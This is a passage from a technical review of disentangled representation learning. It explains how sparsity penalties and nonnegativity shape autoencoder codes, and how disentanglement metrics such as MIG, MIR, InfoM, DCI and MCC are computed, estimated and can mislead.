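A ReLU network with enough units can use rectified pairs, u₊ and (−u)₊, instead of biases. The two activities in each pair add up to |u|, so the L1 penalty equals that of the signed code the pairs replace. The L1 penalty is therefore again lower for mixed codes when the factors are evenly spread and for separated codes when they are sparse, whereas the L2 penalty was the same for separated and mixed pairs.

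When the L1 penalty and nonnegativity are imposed together, the number of units determines the outcome. Suppose the decoder is linear with columns of length 1, the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and their patterns are orthogonal.

- With two units, exact reconstruction leaves the encoder no choice. The decoder can be inverted, so the code must be affine even if the network contains ReLUs. Separate units cost 2.00 and rotated ones 2.83.
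- With four units, pairs become possible. The separated pairs cost 1.00 and the rotated pairs 0.94.
- With very many units, each can handle one narrow range of directions in the plane of s and p. The penalty then approaches the average distance of a data point from the origin, which is 0.77. Almost every unit responds to a particular combination of the two factors.

Extra units lower the penalty and undo the separation. These numbers describe the codes with the lowest penalty, which training may not find. They still show that a correct theorem about affine codes can give the wrong prediction for a wide ReLU autoencoder.

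### Factors that are usually zero

The conflict between biases and pairs disappears if each factor is nonnegative and often exactly zero, because a single unit can then equal the factor without a bias or a second unit. Nonnegativity also rules out units that subtract one factor from another, as in Plumbley's theorem.

Hoyer, in *Non-Negative Sparse Coding*, built a method for data of this kind. It describes nonnegative data X as a product AS, where the columns of A are learned patterns and S holds the activities, and minimises

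½‖X − AS‖² + λ·(sum of all activities in S),

with A and S nonnegative and every column of A at length 1. The last condition closes the scale loophole. For fixed patterns the problem is convex, so a simple update rule finds the best activities. Learning the patterns as well makes it non-convex, and Hoyer gives no guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

Hoyer tested the method on pictures of 3 by 3 pixels composed of ten known features: the six horizontal and vertical bars, and four double bars made of two neighbouring bars. The activities were random, sparse and nonnegative. With ten units, the method recovered all ten features. NMF, which has no activity penalty, could not find them all with any number of units. With six units it found the single bars, which are enough to reproduce every picture exactly, and with ten it missed even some of those. The L1 penalty accounts for the difference,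 because representing a double bar with its own unit adds 1 to the penalty, while using two single-bar units adds 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) again reports that plain NMF does not always find parts and that an explicit sparseness constraint improves the result.

The double bars were true features, so giving them units was correct. But the L1 penalty would favor such units just as strongly if two independent bars happened to appear together. Suppose two features, s and p, have orthogonal patterns, take values of 0 or 1, and are each active with probability r, independently of the other. With separate units, the average penalty is 2r. Adding a third unit that represents both features at once would reduce the penalty for a joint appearance from 2 to 1.41, and the unit for s would then be active only when p is absent.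 At r = 1%, joint appearances make up one sample in 10,000, so the third unit reduces the average penalty very little and is probably more useful elsewhere. At r = 30%, they make up 9% of samples. L1 therefore separates features best when they are rare and the autoencoder has few spare units.

Even without a unit for joint appearances, L1 favours separate units only if the features are not too common. Rotating by 45 degrees, with a rectified pair for the difference of the features, gives an average L1 penalty of √2·r(2 − r). Separate units have a lower penalty as long as r is below 59%. If the decoder has a bias, as it does in many sparse autoencoders, the rotated code can have its origin at the centre of the square. Each of the four combinations then lies on one of its axes at a distance of 0.71, so the penalty is 0.71 whatever r is. Separate units then have the lower penalty only if r is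 below 35%.

### What is known about recovery

Several theorems address the recovery of nonnegative or sparse factors, but most analyse something other than Hoyer's objective. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves that a single ReLU layer can identify the active factors with high probability if the encoder's weights are already close to the true patterns, the patterns overlap little and few factors are active at once. If the patterns have cosines of at most 0.02 and ten factors are active, each with size 1, the other factors contribute at most 0.2 to a unit's input. An inactive factor's unit then receives at most 0.2 and an active one's at least 0.8, so any threshold between these values separates them. With 30 active factors the two ranges can overlap, and no threshold is guaranteed to work. The bias here is negative and keeps the units of inactive factors at zero,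 whereas an affine code uses a positive bias to keep units from being clipped.

*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves that the expected gradient of a ReLU autoencoder's ordinary squared error is very small near the true dictionary, if the code is large enough. Gradient descent would move slowly there, but a small gradient alone doesn't show that the dictionary is a minimum or that training moves towards it. For NMF, *Recovery Guarantee of Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Alternating Updates* (2016) gives an algorithm, with ReLUs in its updates, that provably gets close to the true patterns and tolerates noise.

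Other papers study whether the solution is unique. *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (2022) limits the L1 norm of each nonnegative code instead of penalising it, and maximises a determinant that measures how widely the codes spread. If the true factors are spread widely enough over the permitted region, every global optimum recovers them up to order. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that also covers data with more factors than dimensions, provided few factors are active in each sample and their patterns are nearly orthogonal. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained sparse autoencoders have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, but this agreement does not guarantee that either has found the true factors.

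These results also define success differently. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models factors that are independently zero or positive, and defines full recovery as a code that equals the factors, except that units may be reordered and there may be extra units that are always zero. A code with four half-strength copies of a factor would fail this test, although it is modular. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) advises checking recovery guarantees separately for each feature distribution and inference method, and notes that a sparse autoencoder can still return a reconstruction when its assumptions are false.

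### When one variable needs two units

L1 goes wrong on evenly spread factors when a network encodes them as rectified pairs. In *Convex Efficient Coding* (January 2026), Dorrell and colleagues work out when a network has reason to use such pairs for a single variable. The code can be any nonnegative function of the variable, linear or not, as long as a weighted sum of the units plus a constant recovers the variable. The loss is the activity energy plus λ times the squared decoder weights.

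They find that the best code contains at most two kinds of unit. ON units respond in proportion to how far the variable exceeds some threshold, and OFF units respond in proportion to how far it falls below. Units of the same kind are scaled copies of each other. If the threshold is at the variable's minimum, there are no OFF units, which leaves a single ON channel.

To see when that happens, measure the variable x from its minimum and let S be the probability that x is exactly 0. Once its strength is chosen optimally, a channel with energy E has a total cost of 2√(λE). Raising the threshold from 0 to a small value b has two effects:

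- The ON unit becomes cheaper by 2√λ · b⟨x⟩/√⟨x²⟩, where the angle brackets denote averages.
- An OFF unit appears, with energy b²S and therefore a cost of 2√λ · b√S.

A single channel is best when the second amount is larger, which means

S > ⟨x⟩²/⟨x²⟩.

A variable that is either 0 or 1 needs only one channel if it is 0 more than half the time. The threshold falls to 43% for a variable whose nonzero values are uniform between 0 and 1, and to a third if they follow an exponential distribution. A variable spread continuously over its range has S = 0 and should always be split between two channels. Dorrell and colleagues call one step of the derivation slightly non-rigorous, but when they added more and more zeros to a variable in simulations, the OFF units' range shrank until it disappeared at the predicted point. The result fits a known contrast between the retina, where activity is dense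 and ON and OFF cells are common, and the cortex, where activity is sparser.

Their calculation uses the L2 penalty. With L1 and decoder columns of length 1, the penalty on a pair with threshold b is the average of |x − b|, which is lowest when b is a median. The OFF unit is therefore unnecessary exactly when the variable is at its minimum at least half the time, because the minimum is then a median. The distribution of the other values doesn't matter.

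These two calculations don't show whether two variables will share units, but combined with the earlier ones, they suggest that evenly spread factors are harder to disentangle for two reasons. Splitting a factor into a pair of units reduces the penalty most when the factor is evenly spread, and L1 then favours mixing the pairs. Factors that are usually zero need only one unit each, and L1 tends to keep them apart. The table lists these predictions and the main results for other codes. "Calculated" means worked out for the lowest-penalty codes or for the particular codes compared, without a published theorem.

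| Factors | Code | Penalty | Predicted outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | Signed | L1 | Mixed | Calculated; simulations agree |
| Independent, Laplace | Signed or rectified pairs | L1 | Separated | Calculated |
| Range-independent, orthogonal patterns | Nonnegative affine | L2 on activity and weights | Separated, copies allowed | Proved |
| Range-independent, orthogonal patterns | Nonnegative affine | L1 on activity, L2 on weights | Separated, one unit each | Calculated |
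| Range-independent, overlapping patterns | Nonnegative affine | L1, decoder columns of length 1 | Separated, copies allowed | Calculated |
| Independent, uniform | Rectified pairs | L2, fixed decoder norm | Tie between separated and mixed | Proved |
| Independent, uniform | Rectified pairs | L1 | Mixed | Calculated |
| Nonnegative, rarely active | Nonnegative, no bias | L1 | Separated, unless spare units take over combinations | Calculated for two factors; observed on bars |
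| Exclusive categories, equally likely | Any nonnegative | L2, fixed decoder norm | Separated | Proved for orthogonal patterns |
| One variable, seldom at its minimum | Any nonnegative | L2 on activity and weights | Split into a rectified pair | Derived with one informal step; simulations agree |
| One variable, often at its minimum | Any nonnegative | L2 on activity and weights | Single channel | Derived with one informal step; simulations agree |
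| Independent, evenly spread | Trained nonlinear ReLU network | L2 on activity and weights | Separated | Only observed |

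## The mutual information matrix and the scores read from it

For the codes compared so far, each unit's formula shows which factors it mixes. A trained network provides only the activity of each unit on each input. If the true factors of each input are known, as they are for computer-generated pictures, researchers can measure how much information each unit carries about each factor. A family of disentanglement scores starts from a table of these measurements.

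### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures the uncertainty about its value. If v takes its i-th value with probability P(i), its entropy in bits is

H(v) = −Σᵢ P(i) log₂ P(i).

Suppose the disc now has four sizes and four positions, and all 16 combinations are equally common. Each factor then has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify its value.

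The mutual information between a factor v and a unit z is the average reduction in this uncertainty from observing the unit:

I(v; z) = H(v) − H(v | z),

where H(v | z) is the entropy that remains. Take a unit that is 1 for the two larger sizes and 0 for the two smaller ones. After observing it, two equally likely sizes remain, or 1 bit of entropy, so the unit carries 1 bit about size. It carries nothing about position.

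Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent and positive otherwise. It reaches H(v) when the unit determines the factor exactly. Even rare errors lower it noticeably. A unit that gives the wrong size in one picture out of 40, with the errors spread evenly over the other three sizes, carries only 1.79 of the 2 bits.

Mutual information doesn't depend on the form of the relationship between a unit and a factor. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give the example of rectangles with length x. Since lengths are positive, x and x² determine each other, so a unit that holds x² carries as much information about the length as one that holds x. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, prefer mutual information to correlation and linear prediction for this reason. But mutual information doesn't measure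 how easily a simple predictor could recover the factor, so explicitness needs a separate score.

### Reading the matrix by eye

The mutual information matrix has a row for each latent unit and a column for each factor. (Some papers, including that of Hsu and colleagues, define it the other way round.) Here are four examples for the disc, with the information about size first in each row and the information about position second:

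- **Clean:** (1.8, 0), (0, 1.8)
- **Duplicated:** (1.8, 0), (1.8, 0), (0, 1.8)
- **One mixed unit:** (1, 1), (0, 0)
- **Two mixed units:** (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.6)

Papers usually print the matrix as a heatmap in which brighter cells hold more information. The clean matrix has one bright cell in every row and every column. In the duplicated matrix, the column for size has two bright cells, but each row still has only one, so the code is modular without being compact. A latent that mixes factors has several bright cells in its row. The order of the rows has no meaning. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) sorts them to put the largest entries on the diagonal, which makes a clean matrix easier to recognise.

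The third matrix could come from a unit with four levels of activity, one for each combination of size (small or large) and position (left or right). This unit carries 1 bit about each factor, and the second unit never changes.

A code with one unit for the sum of the factors and another for their difference produces roughly the fourth matrix. If size s and position p are each numbered from 0 to 3, the sum s + p has an entropy of 2.66 bits. Given the size, the position can still take any of its four values, so 2 bits of uncertainty about the sum remain. The unit that holds the sum therefore carries 0.66 bits about size and, by symmetry, 0.66 bits about position. The same is true of the unit that holds s − p.

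Together these two units determine both factors, which carry 4 bits of information, but the four matrix entries add up to only 2.62 bits. A mixed code can therefore produce a matrix whose entries are all low, and a heatmap can hide this if each matrix gets its own colour scale. Whittington and colleagues plot the matrix for an unconstrained linear network on a scale from 0 to 0.6 and the matrix for a network with their constraints on a scale from 0 to 2.25.

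A unit that mixes factors can have zero mutual information with each of them. If two independent factors are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, their product is independent of either factor alone, as noted earlier, so a unit that holds this product has a zero entry for both factors. The matrix cannot detect this kind of mixing because each entry measures the information between one unit and one factor.

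### Estimating the entries

If both the unit and the factor take only a few values, counting is enough. Let P(i, j) be the share of samples in which the factor has its i-th value and the unit its j-th. The mutual information is then

I(v; z) = Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

which equals the difference of entropies above. Most latent units are continuous, though, and their activity rarely takes the same value twice.

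The simplest solution is to divide the unit's range into bins and treat all activities in a bin as equal. Ridgeway and Mozer use 20 bins of equal width. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the estimate depends on the number of bins. It can be too high or too low.

Using too few bins loses information. Suppose a factor has 40 equally common values, or 5.32 bits, and a unit follows it perfectly in equal steps. With 20 bins, each bin contains two of the values, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the estimate is 4.32 bits, only 81% of the true amount. Equal-width bins also lose information when there are outliers, which are common in sparse codes. If a unit's activity is between 0 and 3 in every picture except one, where it reaches 100, each of the 20 bins is 5 wide. All the other pictures then fall into the first bin, and the estimate misses almost all of the unit's information.

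Too many bins create information that isn't there. In the extreme case, every sample has a bin to itself. The bin then identifies the sample and with it the value of every factor, so every unit appears to carry the full entropy of every factor. Less extreme cases follow from a standard statistical test of independence, the likelihood-ratio test. If a unit and a factor are independent, and the samples fall into B_z bins for the unit and B_v values for the factor, the estimate from N samples averages about

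(B_v − 1)(B_z − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

instead of zero. For a factor with four values, 20 bins and 1,000 samples, this is 0.04 bits, which hardly matters. For a factor with 40 values it is 0.53 bits. Increasing the sample to 10,000 reduces that to 0.05. The error is therefore largest for factors with many values, and a small sample can make a clean code look mixed.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. Hsu and colleagues use a version of the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator for a continuous unit and a discrete factor. For each picture, it looks at the other pictures with the same factor value and finds the distance to the third nearest, measured in the unit's activity. It then counts all pictures within that distance, whatever their factor value.

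Suppose the factor is the disc's size, which has four equally common values. If the unit is unrelated to size, only about a quarter of the nearby pictures share the same size, so the count is about 12. If the unit separates the sizes well, the count is 3. Apart from a correction for small counts, the estimate is the average of log₂(12/count), which is 0 bits in the first case and 2 in the second.

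Hsu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models with continuous units. The choice of bins changed the scores drastically, while the number of neighbours made little difference. This favours the nearest-neighbour method, although a stable estimate isn't necessarily correct. A ReLU unit can be exactly zero in many pictures, in which case a picture's nearest neighbours on that unit can all be at distance zero, and the estimator needs a rule for ties.

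A third method works only for variational autoencoders. Their encoder turns each picture into a probability distribution for every unit, usually a Gaussian, instead of a single activity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use these distributions directly:

1. Draw an activity for the unit from the distribution of one picture.
2. Average the density of that activity over all pictures with the same factor value.
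3. Average its density over all pictures in the dataset.
4. Take the logarithm of the first average divided by the second, and average the result over many draws.

The result estimates the mutual information without bins, but it requires a pass through the whole dataset. In a plain autoencoder, each distribution shrinks to a single point, so almost every activity identifies its picture. This produces the same false result as giving every sample its own bin.

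Step 2 also requires knowing how often each picture occurs for a given factor value, which is simple if the dataset was built from all combinations of factor values. A variant called RMIG instead uses how often each factor value occurs for a given picture. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) notes that this makes RMIG usable on datasets whose factors nobody controlled.

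### Normalising the entries and dropping inactive units

A unit cannot carry more information about a factor than the factor's entropy, H(v). Chen and colleagues therefore divide each entry by H(v), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues do the same. They avoid dividing by the unit's entropy because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale and can be negative. For example, a variable spread evenly over an interval of length ½ has an entropy of −1 bit.

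Many trained codes contain units that the decoder ignores or that hardly vary. Their true entries in the matrix are close to zero, but the estimates may not be. In a model that Hsu and colleagues trained on MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm pictures, two units with almost no range seemed to carry substantial information about background colour and camera height, but changing these units had no effect on the decoded pictures.

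Leaving out the rows for inactive units can considerably change scores that average over units. For a β-VAE trained on Falcor3D, a set of images of one scene under varying lighting and camera positions, leaving them out raised the modularity score of Hsu and colleagues from 0.47 to 0.71 and their compactness score from 0.51 to 0.70.

The difficulty is deciding which units are inactive. Hsu and colleagues count a unit with discrete values as inactive only if it never changes. For continuous units, they divide each unit's range by the largest range in the code and drop units whose ratio is below 1/20, a threshold they call heuristic. Whittington and colleagues also exclude inactive units but set no threshold.

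Because of the scale loophole described earlier, an informative unit can fall below such a threshold if large decoder weights make up for its small activity. If the training method does not fix the scale of the units, it is safer to test whether changing a unit changes the decoder's output.

### MIG and InfoC compare units for each factor

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG, to compare variational autoencoders without training a classifier. For each of the K factors, take the two units that carry the most information about it, subtract the smaller amount from the larger, and divide by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average over factors:

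MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best unit; vₖ) − I(second-best unit; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Chen and colleagues considered a simpler score, the average information about each factor in its best unit, without subtracting the information in the second-best. The subtraction keeps the score low in two cases. When a rotation mixes the factors, several units carry similar amounts of information about each factor, so the gap is small. The gap is also small when several units represent the same factor, which Chen and colleagues regard as unnecessary. MIG is therefore a compactness score, computed down the columns of the matrix.

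Some papers describe MIG incorrectly. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) presents it as the gap between the two largest entries for each unit, which would make it a modularity score. Hsu and colleagues also mention it as a modularity score, although they correctly class it under compactness later in the same section.

InfoC, their own compactness score, replaces the gap with a share. For each factor, divide the information in the best unit by the total over all active units:

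cₖ = maxⱼ I(zⱼ; vₖ) / Σⱼ I(zⱼ; vₖ).

With J active units, this share cannot be below 1/J. InfoC is the average c̄ of the shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

InfoC = (c̄ − 1/J) / (1 − 1/J).

The rescaling fails if only one active unit remains, because the formula becomes 0/0.

### The modularity score, MIR and InfoM compare factors for each unit

Modularity requires looking along the rows. Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row with an ideal one that keeps the largest entry and sets the rest to zero. The score for unit j is

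1 − Σₖ I(zⱼ; vₖ)² / [(K − 1) · maxₖ I(zⱼ; vₖ)²],

where the sum leaves out the unit's favourite factor, the one with the largest entry. This is 1 if the unit carries information about one factor only, and 0 if it carries the same amount about all of them. The code's score is the average over units.

Whittington and colleagues defined the mutual information ratio, MIR, because their theorems allow several units to share a factor and MIG would count this against the code. For each active unit, they divide the largest entry in the row by the row's total:

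rⱼ = maxₖ I(zⱼ; vₖ) / Σₖ I(zⱼ; vₖ).

This share is at least 1/K, so they rescale its average r̄ over the active units:

MIR = (r̄ − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Squaring the mutual information makes Ridgeway and Mozer's score much more lenient than MIR. Suppose there are six factors, and a unit carries 1 bit about one of them and half a bit about each of the other five. Most of what it carries is about those five, yet its squared score is 0.75, compared with a rescaled share of 0.14 under MIR.

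The squared score also stays too high when the code is noisy, as Carbonneau and colleagues found by gradually changing a code from a perfect copy of the factors to random numbers. Random units carry no information about the factors, but one estimated entry in each row is still the largest by chance, and dividing by it makes the row look partly modular. MIR can also be above zero for pure noise because it divides by the row's own total.

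When the code is good, small errors in the entries have the opposite effect on MIR. With six factors, if a unit carries 1.8 bits about one factor and the estimator adds 0.05 bits for each of the others, the rescaled share drops from 1 to 0.85, while the squared score stays at 0.999. MIG hardly changes if the estimator adds about the same amount to every entry in a column, because the subtraction cancels the error. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that MIR looks low even for nearly perfect codes. They do not propose it as a gold standard and expect it to behave badly in some cases, such as spiral-shaped functions.

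InfoM, the modularity score of Hsu and colleagues, is nearly identical to MIR, and the two papers share two authors, Dorrell and Whittington. It uses the same share, average over active units and rescaling. The formulas differ only in that InfoM first divides each entry by the entropy of its factor. If all factors have the same entropy, as in the disc example, MIR and InfoM are equal.

The difference can be large if the entropies are unequal. MPI3D has seven factors, among them the object's size, with two values or 1 bit, and the arm's horizontal position, with 40 values or 5.32 bits. Consider a unit that carries 1 bit about each. Its share for MIR is one half, which becomes 0.42 after rescaling. For InfoM, the unit carries all the information about size but only 19% of the information about position, so its share is 0.84, or 0.82 after rescaling. MIR measures how much of the unit's information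 concerns its favourite factor. InfoM is better suited to comparing datasets whose factors have different numbers of values, but it is more forgiving towards a unit that adds a little of a fine-grained factor to a coarse one. (In InfoC, the factor's entropy cancels out of the share, so normalising makes no difference.)

Hsu and colleagues chose the share over a gap because a gap depends only on the two largest entries. A unit with entries (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same gap as one with entries (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but their rescaled shares are 0.60 and 0.14.

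This objection applies to MIG-sup, a companion to MIG that takes the normalised gap between each unit's two best factors and averages it over units. Carbonneau and colleagues add that its result depends heavily on which units one counts as active, and that there is no objective way to choose. They also describe JEMMIG, which makes MIG sensitive to mixing by adding the joint entropy of the factor and its best unit. For each factor, it is

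H(v, best unit) − I(v; best unit) + I(v; second-best unit),

and lower values are better. A noise-free unit that holds only the disc's size gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 bits for that factor. If one unit stores all 16 combinations of size and position and the others are inactive, the result is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 bits.

### The axis alignment score uses both directions

Allen combines rows and columns in one number, the axis alignment score. Add up the largest entry of every row, add up the largest entry of every column, and divide the average of these two sums by the total of the matrix:

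AAS = (sum of row maxima + sum of column maxima) / (2 × sum of all entries).

Allen motivates the score with the entropy of the information in each row and column, but the formula uses only the maxima. The score is 1 if every row and every column has at most one nonzero entry.

The axis alignment score adds up the entries before dividing, so a unit that carries 0.05 bits counts for much less than one that carries 1.8 bits. MIR counts both equally once they qualify as active, so it depends more on the threshold for inactive units.

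However, the score is not rescaled, so its lowest value depends on the size of the matrix. If all entries are equal, the score is 0.50 for two units and two factors, but 0.15 for the ten units and five factors in Allen's experiment on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. Scores from matrices of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

### Four matrices, scored

In the four matrices for the disc, both factors have an entropy of 2 bits. The calculations for MIG and MIR are short:

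- In the clean matrix, the gap for each factor is 1.8 − 0, and dividing by 2 gives a MIG of 0.9. Each unit's information concerns one factor only, so MIR is 1.
- Adding a duplicate unit for size reduces the gap for size to 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. The gap for position still gives 0.9, so MIG is the average of the two, 0.45. MIR remains 1.
- With one mixed unit, the gap for each factor is 1 − 0, so MIG is 0.5. The unit's share is one half, the lowest possible with two factors, so MIR is 0. The inactive unit doesn't count.
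- With two mixed units, the gaps are 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the shares are again one half. Both scores are 0.

The table adds the other scores. The scores computed along rows leave out the inactive unit of the third matrix.

| Matrix | MIG | InfoC | Ridgeway and Mozer | MIR and InfoM | Axis alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
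| One mixed unit | 0.50 | 1 with the inactive unit, undefined without it | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two mixed units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

MIG is higher for the code with one mixed unit than for the duplicated code, although only the duplicated code is modular. The duplicate is harmless if the aim is for each unit to have a single meaning. Duplicating position as well would reduce MIG to 0. Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed this with codes that held two or four exact copies of every factor. MIG was 0 in both cases, while MIG-sup and Ridgeway and Mozer's score were 1. When they represented angles by their sine and cosine, MIG was again 0 and Ridgeway and Mozer's score was again 1, but MIG-sup was only 0.7 because neither the sine nor the cosine alone determines the angle.

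Under an L2 activity penalty, several weaker copies of a unit can incur no more penalty than the original, so a nonnegative autoencoder can reach an optimal, disentangled code and still have a MIG of 0. Rectified pairs can also have a MIG of 0. Let a factor take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with equal probability, and let two units hold its positive and its negative part. Each unit is zero half the time and carries 1.5 bits about the factor, so the gap is 0. MIR is 1 because neither unit responds to anything else. An L1 activity penalty combined with a squared weight penalty favours a single unit over copies, so MIG and MIR should agree more often for affine codes trained that way. If a comparison of L1 and L2 penalties relies only on MIG, a difference in compactness could therefore look like a difference in disentanglement.

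MIG can also be high when one unit mixes both factors. If one unit has a different activity level for each of the 16 discs and the other unit is inactive, the rows are (2, 2) and (0, 0). MIG is then 1, its maximum, and MIR is 0. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that any single-unit code satisfies compactness, whether or not the unit mixes factors.

In *FAVAE*, Yamada, Kim and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in trained networks. They trained variational autoencoders on sequences. Their simplest dataset contained 20 trajectories that differed in goal, direction of curvature and degree of curvature. When the penalty on the information in the code was strong, one unit could encode all three factors, and MIG became large. They excluded such runs from their results. The problem is probably less common in datasets such as Shapes3D, which has 480,000 combinations of factor values,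 because one noisy unit cannot distinguish that many.

MIR also does not check whether the code represents every factor. If one unit follows size and no unit follows position, MIR is 1, even if the unit carries only 0.1 bits about size. The same is true of InfoM and the score of Ridgeway and Mozer, who therefore recommend reporting explicitness alongside modularity. The columns of the matrix provide a quick first check, since a factor that no unit follows usually has an empty column. But each entry concerns a single unit, so low values in a column can also mean that several units carry the factor jointly, as when one unit encodes the sum of size and position and another encodes their difference.

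## Predictor-based scores and the ways scores mislead

A second family of scores uses predictors trained to recover the factors from the code. Unlike an entry of the mutual information matrix, a predictor can use the whole code, so it also recovers factors that several units encode jointly.

### DCI, SAP, InfoE and the mean correlation coefficient

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, consists of three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Computing them requires training one predictor per factor on the whole code, usually a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights or an ensemble of decision trees. A unit's importance for a factor is how much that factor's predictor uses the unit. In a linear regression, this is the unit's absolute weight, and in decision trees it can be the share of splits that use the unit. The importances form a matrix R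 with a row for each unit and a column for each factor.

Disentanglement comes from the rows. Divide each row by its total to get shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. With K factors, unit i then scores

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. It is 1 if the unit matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is a weighted average, in which each unit's weight is its share of all the importance in the matrix. Units that no predictor uses therefore drop out without a threshold. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, so it measures compactness. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors.

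Suppose three units have these importances for the disc's size and position: (0.8, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.8). The first and third units score 1 and the second scores 0. Their weights, in unit order, are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so disentanglement is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. For each factor, one unit has 0.8 of the importance, another has 0.2 and the third has none, which gives a completeness of 0.54.

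Because DCI uses entropy, it penalizes small amounts of mixing more than MIR does. With two factors, a unit that has 90% of its importance on one of them scores 0.53 under DCI. A unit with the same shares of mutual information would score 0.80 under MIR.

SAP (separated attribute predictability) resembles MIG but uses prediction instead of mutual information. It measures how accurately each unit alone predicts each factor. For continuous factors, this accuracy is the R² of a linear regression, the share of the factor's variance that the prediction explains. The score is the difference in accuracy between the best and second-best units for each factor, averaged over factors, so it measures compactness.

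Hsu and colleagues measure explicitness with InfoE:

InfoE = (1/K) Σₖ [L₀(vₖ) − L(vₖ)] / L₀(vₖ).

Here L(vₖ) is the average loss of the best linear predictor of factor vₖ from the whole code, and L₀(vₖ) is the loss of the best guess without the code. For discrete factors, the predictor is a logistic regression and the loss is the remaining uncertainty about the factor. If the disc has four equally common sizes, guessing leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A regression that reduces this to 0.5 bits scores 0.75 for size. For continuous factors, the ratio equals R².

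Papers on identifiability most often use the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is the average absolute correlation between matched units and factors, using the one-to-one matching with the highest total. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and a related field, causal representation learning. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

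MCC can be well above zero even when the latents mix the factors completely. For two uncorrelated factors of equal variance, this happens with a 45-degree rotation, which has an MCC of 0.71, the lowest value that any rotation can produce. The earlier rotation with entries 0.8 and 0.6 has an MCC of 0.80.

### Two audits

Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2019) tested whether five scores are high for every code with the property they should measure and low for every other code. Only MIG passed both tests, while DCI, SAP and the FactorVAE score failed both. The FactorVAE score is computed by fixing one factor, varying the others, and checking whether the unit that varies least reveals which factor was fixed. Three units that each mixed three factors, with weights such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, scored a perfect 1, because each unit only has to be slightly more sensitive to its own factor than the other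 units are.

Joshi and colleagues also built codes from formulas instead of training networks, so any wrong score was due to the metric. Their codes included exact copies of the factors, curved copies, linear mixtures, codes with missing factors or extra units, and random noise. They combined these with independent factors, correlated factors, and factors that were functions of other factors. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions.

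No score passed every test in the later study. MIG failed three of the four requirements and only partly met the fourth, although it had passed the earlier audit by Sepliarskaia and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the audit tested whether MIG measures compactness when the mutual information is known exactly, while the later study varied the correlations, the numbers of units and factors, and the sample size.

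Hand-built counterexamples show that a score can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice. On two image datasets, dSprites and Cars3D, Sepliarskaia and colleagues found that all the scores ranked trained models similarly. Hsu and colleagues compared their own scores with DCI's and found rank correlations of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. That is enough agreement to tell very good models from very bad ones, but not to choose between models with similar scores.

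### Correlated factors

If two factors are correlated, a unit that encodes only one of them also carries information about the other. For example, let s and p each be −1 or 1 equally often and have the same value in 90% of samples. A unit that encodes only s then carries 1 bit about s and 0.53 bits about p, so MIR is only 0.31 even though the unit encodes a single factor.

Dorrell and colleagues repair this with CInfoM, the modularity score they used in their nonlinear experiments. It replaces each entry of the matrix with the information the unit carries about a factor when all the other factors are already known. For the unit z that holds s, this is

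I(z; s | p) = I(z; s, p) − I(z; p) = 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

Knowing p leaves exactly 0.47 bits of uncertainty about s. CInfoM divides by this remaining uncertainty, so the entry for s is 1. The entry for p is 0 because z carries no information about p once s is known. The rest of the calculation follows InfoM and gives a score of 1.

Conditioning also detects a unit that holds the product of s and p when s and p are independent, which the ordinary matrix misses. The product determines s once p is known, and p once s is known, so both conditional entries are 1 and CInfoM is 0.

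CInfoM needs more data than the score it repairs, because its nearest-neighbour estimator compares samples that share the same combination of factor values, and six factors with ten values each have a million combinations. Dorrell and colleagues restrict it to discrete factors because the calculation involves a unit's information about many factors at once. CInfoM is also undefined if one factor is a function of the others, because it divides by the uncertainty that remains about that factor once the others are known, which is zero. For experiments in which a linear readout had to recover the factors, they used a version that counts only linearly readable information.

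MCC has the opposite problem, because correlation can make a mixed code look pure. Suppose two units hold s + εp and εs + p, where s and p have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each unit's correlation with its main factor is

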